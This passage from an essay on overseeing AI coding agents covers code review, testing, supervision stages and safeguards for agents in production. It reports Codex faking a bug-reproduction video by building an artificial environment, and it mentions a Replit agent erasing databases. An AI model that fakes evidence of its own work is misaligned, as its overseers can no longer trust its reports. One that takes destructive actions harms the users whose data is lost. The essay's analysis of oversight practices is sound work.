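The checkout repair shows how the first two shortcuts can fail together. The agent's plan, "fix the double tax on discounted orders", would have been correct, and the tests passed. A reviewer who checked only the plan and the tests would have merged a change to the wrong module.

The developers had good reasons for not reviewing the agents' code thoroughly. They found it harder to read than their own, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent quite some time finding where to change a font size. Each correction also meant reviewing everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. On Greptile's leaderboard, Devin needed the fewest revisions of any agent, at 2.11 cycles per merged pull request. If the reviewer rereads everything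 in each cycle, a review that takes 20 minutes per cycle would take about 42 minutes in total.

That much rereading must be tiring, but neither the interviews nor the comment counts can show how much of the skimming comes from fatigue and how much from lack of time. A company could get some idea by checking whether reviewers miss bugs more often in the last reviews of the day.

A newer study, *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), separates review from the watching that comes before it. In the study, 19 experienced developers worked on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then drew diagrams of how they supervised their agents. The researchers compared the diagrams with Thomas Sheridan's classic five-stage account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They needed seven stages to describe the developers'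 work: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

Two of the changes concern whether people watch the agent or leave. Waiting became a separate stage because developers distinguished it from monitoring. One used the time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Review also became a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had treated it as part of monitoring. One developer explained that a plan never captures everything they want, so the agent guesses the rest, and the guesses show up only in the finished work.

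Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 discussions on Reddit. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. A third of these (366) concerned review, and only 73 concerned monitoring. People write about what troubles them, so these counts don't measure how they spend their time, but they fit the interviews.

Review was also the stage developers most often handed to other agents. Some used a model from a different company, hoping it would have different blind spots. Others ran separate checks for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because an agent told to look for everything gave generic advice. Many still read the code themselves afterward. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". This may matter more as agents write more of the code, since a reviewer who no longer knows the system can't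 tell whether a change belongs in it.

### Tests in place of reading

Some practitioners think teams should not try to preserve careful reading. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review is no longer worth the time, because developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their hours on it and improving AI reviewers leave fewer defects for people to find. The argument depends on how many defects remain. If the best agents find a third, as in *CR-Bench-v2*, two-thirds are left, and a person needs to catch only some of those for the review to be worth the time.

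The engineer Dan Luu makes a stronger case in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. It rests on testing and doesn't require AI reviewers to be good. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small maker of computer processors that didn't review code by default. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers, and roughly 1,000 machines generating and running tests around the clock. Most of these tests used random inputs, a method called fuzzing. By Luu's account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, far fewer than software companies that rely on review.

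The checkout shows why random tests can work better than handwritten ones. A program could generate thousands of orders with random products, addresses and discounts, and check that the shop charges tax exactly once on each. If one order in ten has a discount, the chance that 100 random orders all miss the bug is about 0.003%. The developer doesn't have to think of discounted orders as a special case, but someone has to state the tax rule, and the program has to vary the discounts.

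According to Luu, agents write poor tests when left to themselves, and their fuzzers find real bugs but miss basic cases that a hurried person would have included. So skipping review is safe only if someone puts serious effort into the tests. Luu estimates that testing took about 55% of all effort at Centaur, and few teams that merge agents' work unread are likely to do as much. In Amplifying's table, the agents whose work people reviewed least tended to change test files more often, which could mean that some teams do rely on tests instead. It could also be a coincidence, since the table covers only six agents with very different users, and adding a test file doesn't mean that the test is good.

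METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. This is evidence against treating a fixed set of tests as proof that a patch will satisfy the people responsible for a project. It is weaker evidence against relying on Luu's tests, which keep changing and are much more thorough.

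Cognition's engineers built whole products by letting agents merge their code automatically, without human review. Yan says that in December 2025 this worked for about two weeks. By then, a single button might exist in ten places, each version slightly different, and changing its color meant finding them all. The engineers went back to reviewing. Murray has seen similar decay in his consulting clients' code, where agents copy whatever patterns they find and so spread the habits of the least careful engineer.

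Testing the product wouldn't catch this, because all ten buttons work. Automatic rules can catch some of it. For example, Murray's clients reject any pull request that uses a certain Python function, because agents use it to keep code from failing when it should. Luu would probably agree with Yan about the cause, having found that anything nobody constrains "will rapidly degrade" when agents make hundreds of changes a day. They disagree about whether preventing this requires a person to read the code. Luu's experience at Centaur is good evidence that a company can do without routine review, but the engineers there were human and tested far more than those at most companies. At Luu's current employer, people still review every fix from an automated support-ticket system.

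Devin can run an application, click through it and return a labeled video of the test. The podcast's host says that after seeing one of these videos he no longer needs to look at the code. But in 2025, Codex gave Luu a convincing video of a bug appearing after a particular change. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the result. Models have improved since then, but the video still comes from the agent whose work is being checked, so a separate system should run and record the test.

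### Agents outside software

Few fields outside software have anything like a test suite. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use, both conducted between April and November 2025. The systems were used in 26 fields, including finance, health care and human resources. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a payment goes wrong or a patient's approval is late.

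Most of these agents didn't need to be fast. Of the 53 systems with survey answers about response time, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, though with a sample this small that figure could easily be off by 12 or 13 points. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could run while the user did something else, and some collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight. Five teams needed answers in real time, including two that built voice agents. The teams said that an agent that takes several minutes is still about ten times faster than the people who did the work before.

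The teams called running costs negligible next to the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work, so they used the most capable models they could get. Similarly, under GitHub's token billing, the developer's time usually cost much more than the tokens.

These agents nevertheless had limited autonomy. Of 60 systems, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. People also checked the results in 74% of the systems for which there was an answer to a question about evaluation. Some teams had a second model score each answer, then had experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing a random sample is a good idea for code too, because it shows how often the automatic checks miss a problem and takes much less work than reading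 everything.

The fieldwork ended just before the release of the models that Murray credits with the change in coding. Newer evidence points to much longer runs, at least in coding, from Alberti's eight hours to the combined total of about 71 hours a day that agents ran for OpenAI's heaviest internal users. But these people work at AI companies, in the field where errors are easiest to test for. Better models alone may not persuade an insurer to allow 100 steps where it now allows ten, since its staff would still have no quick way to check the result. Alberti expects that within a year or two, 90% of agent sessions at engineering teams will start without a request, with the agent finding a problem and sending a proposed fix. People would then also have to review work they never asked for.

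### Harm that comes before the review

A pull request is only a proposal, so if Devin spends the night on the wrong approach, the developer loses up to $144 of tokens and a day's progress, but customers notice nothing. Reviewing the pull request at noon instead of eight in the morning doesn't add to the damage.

That changes once someone merges the code and it goes live. Suppose a faulty change charges customers $4 too much on 50 orders an hour. The shop owes $100 in refunds if she catches it after half an hour, but $1,600 if she finds it after eight hours of sleep, and many more customers are annoyed. Later review still helps, but less with every hour. Automatic merging is therefore riskier in a company that also releases merged code automatically, because customers may run into a bug before anyone reviews the change.

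Some harm happens before there is a pull request to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from Replit that erased databases. An agent might also send a customer's data to an outside service or post a password where others can read it. The finished code might still look perfect, so a reviewer could read every line and miss what had happened, and testing the code wouldn't help. Even if she noticed, she could restore a database only if a backup existed, and she couldn't take back leaked data.

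Companies have to put safeguards in place before the run starts. Murray warns that when an agent runs on the same machine as its tools, its passwords usually have to be there too, and the agent may accidentally leak them. Cognition keeps the part of Devin that makes decisions on a separate system from the machine Devin works on. Yan advises putting only the most limited credentials on that machine, because the agent can reach anything there. Companies can also give the agent a local copy of the database, so it can test its work without access to real customer records.

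The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* used similar limits. One agent that investigates system failures had read-only access, through an interface that hid the details of the production system, and it gave engineers a report. Read-only access works whether or not a developer is watching. Other agents could write only inside a sandbox, where automatic checks ran before anything reached the real system. Agents that dealt with outside customers often needed a person's approval at critical steps. These approvals have the same weaknesses as any permission prompt, including the inattention that auto mode is meant to address.
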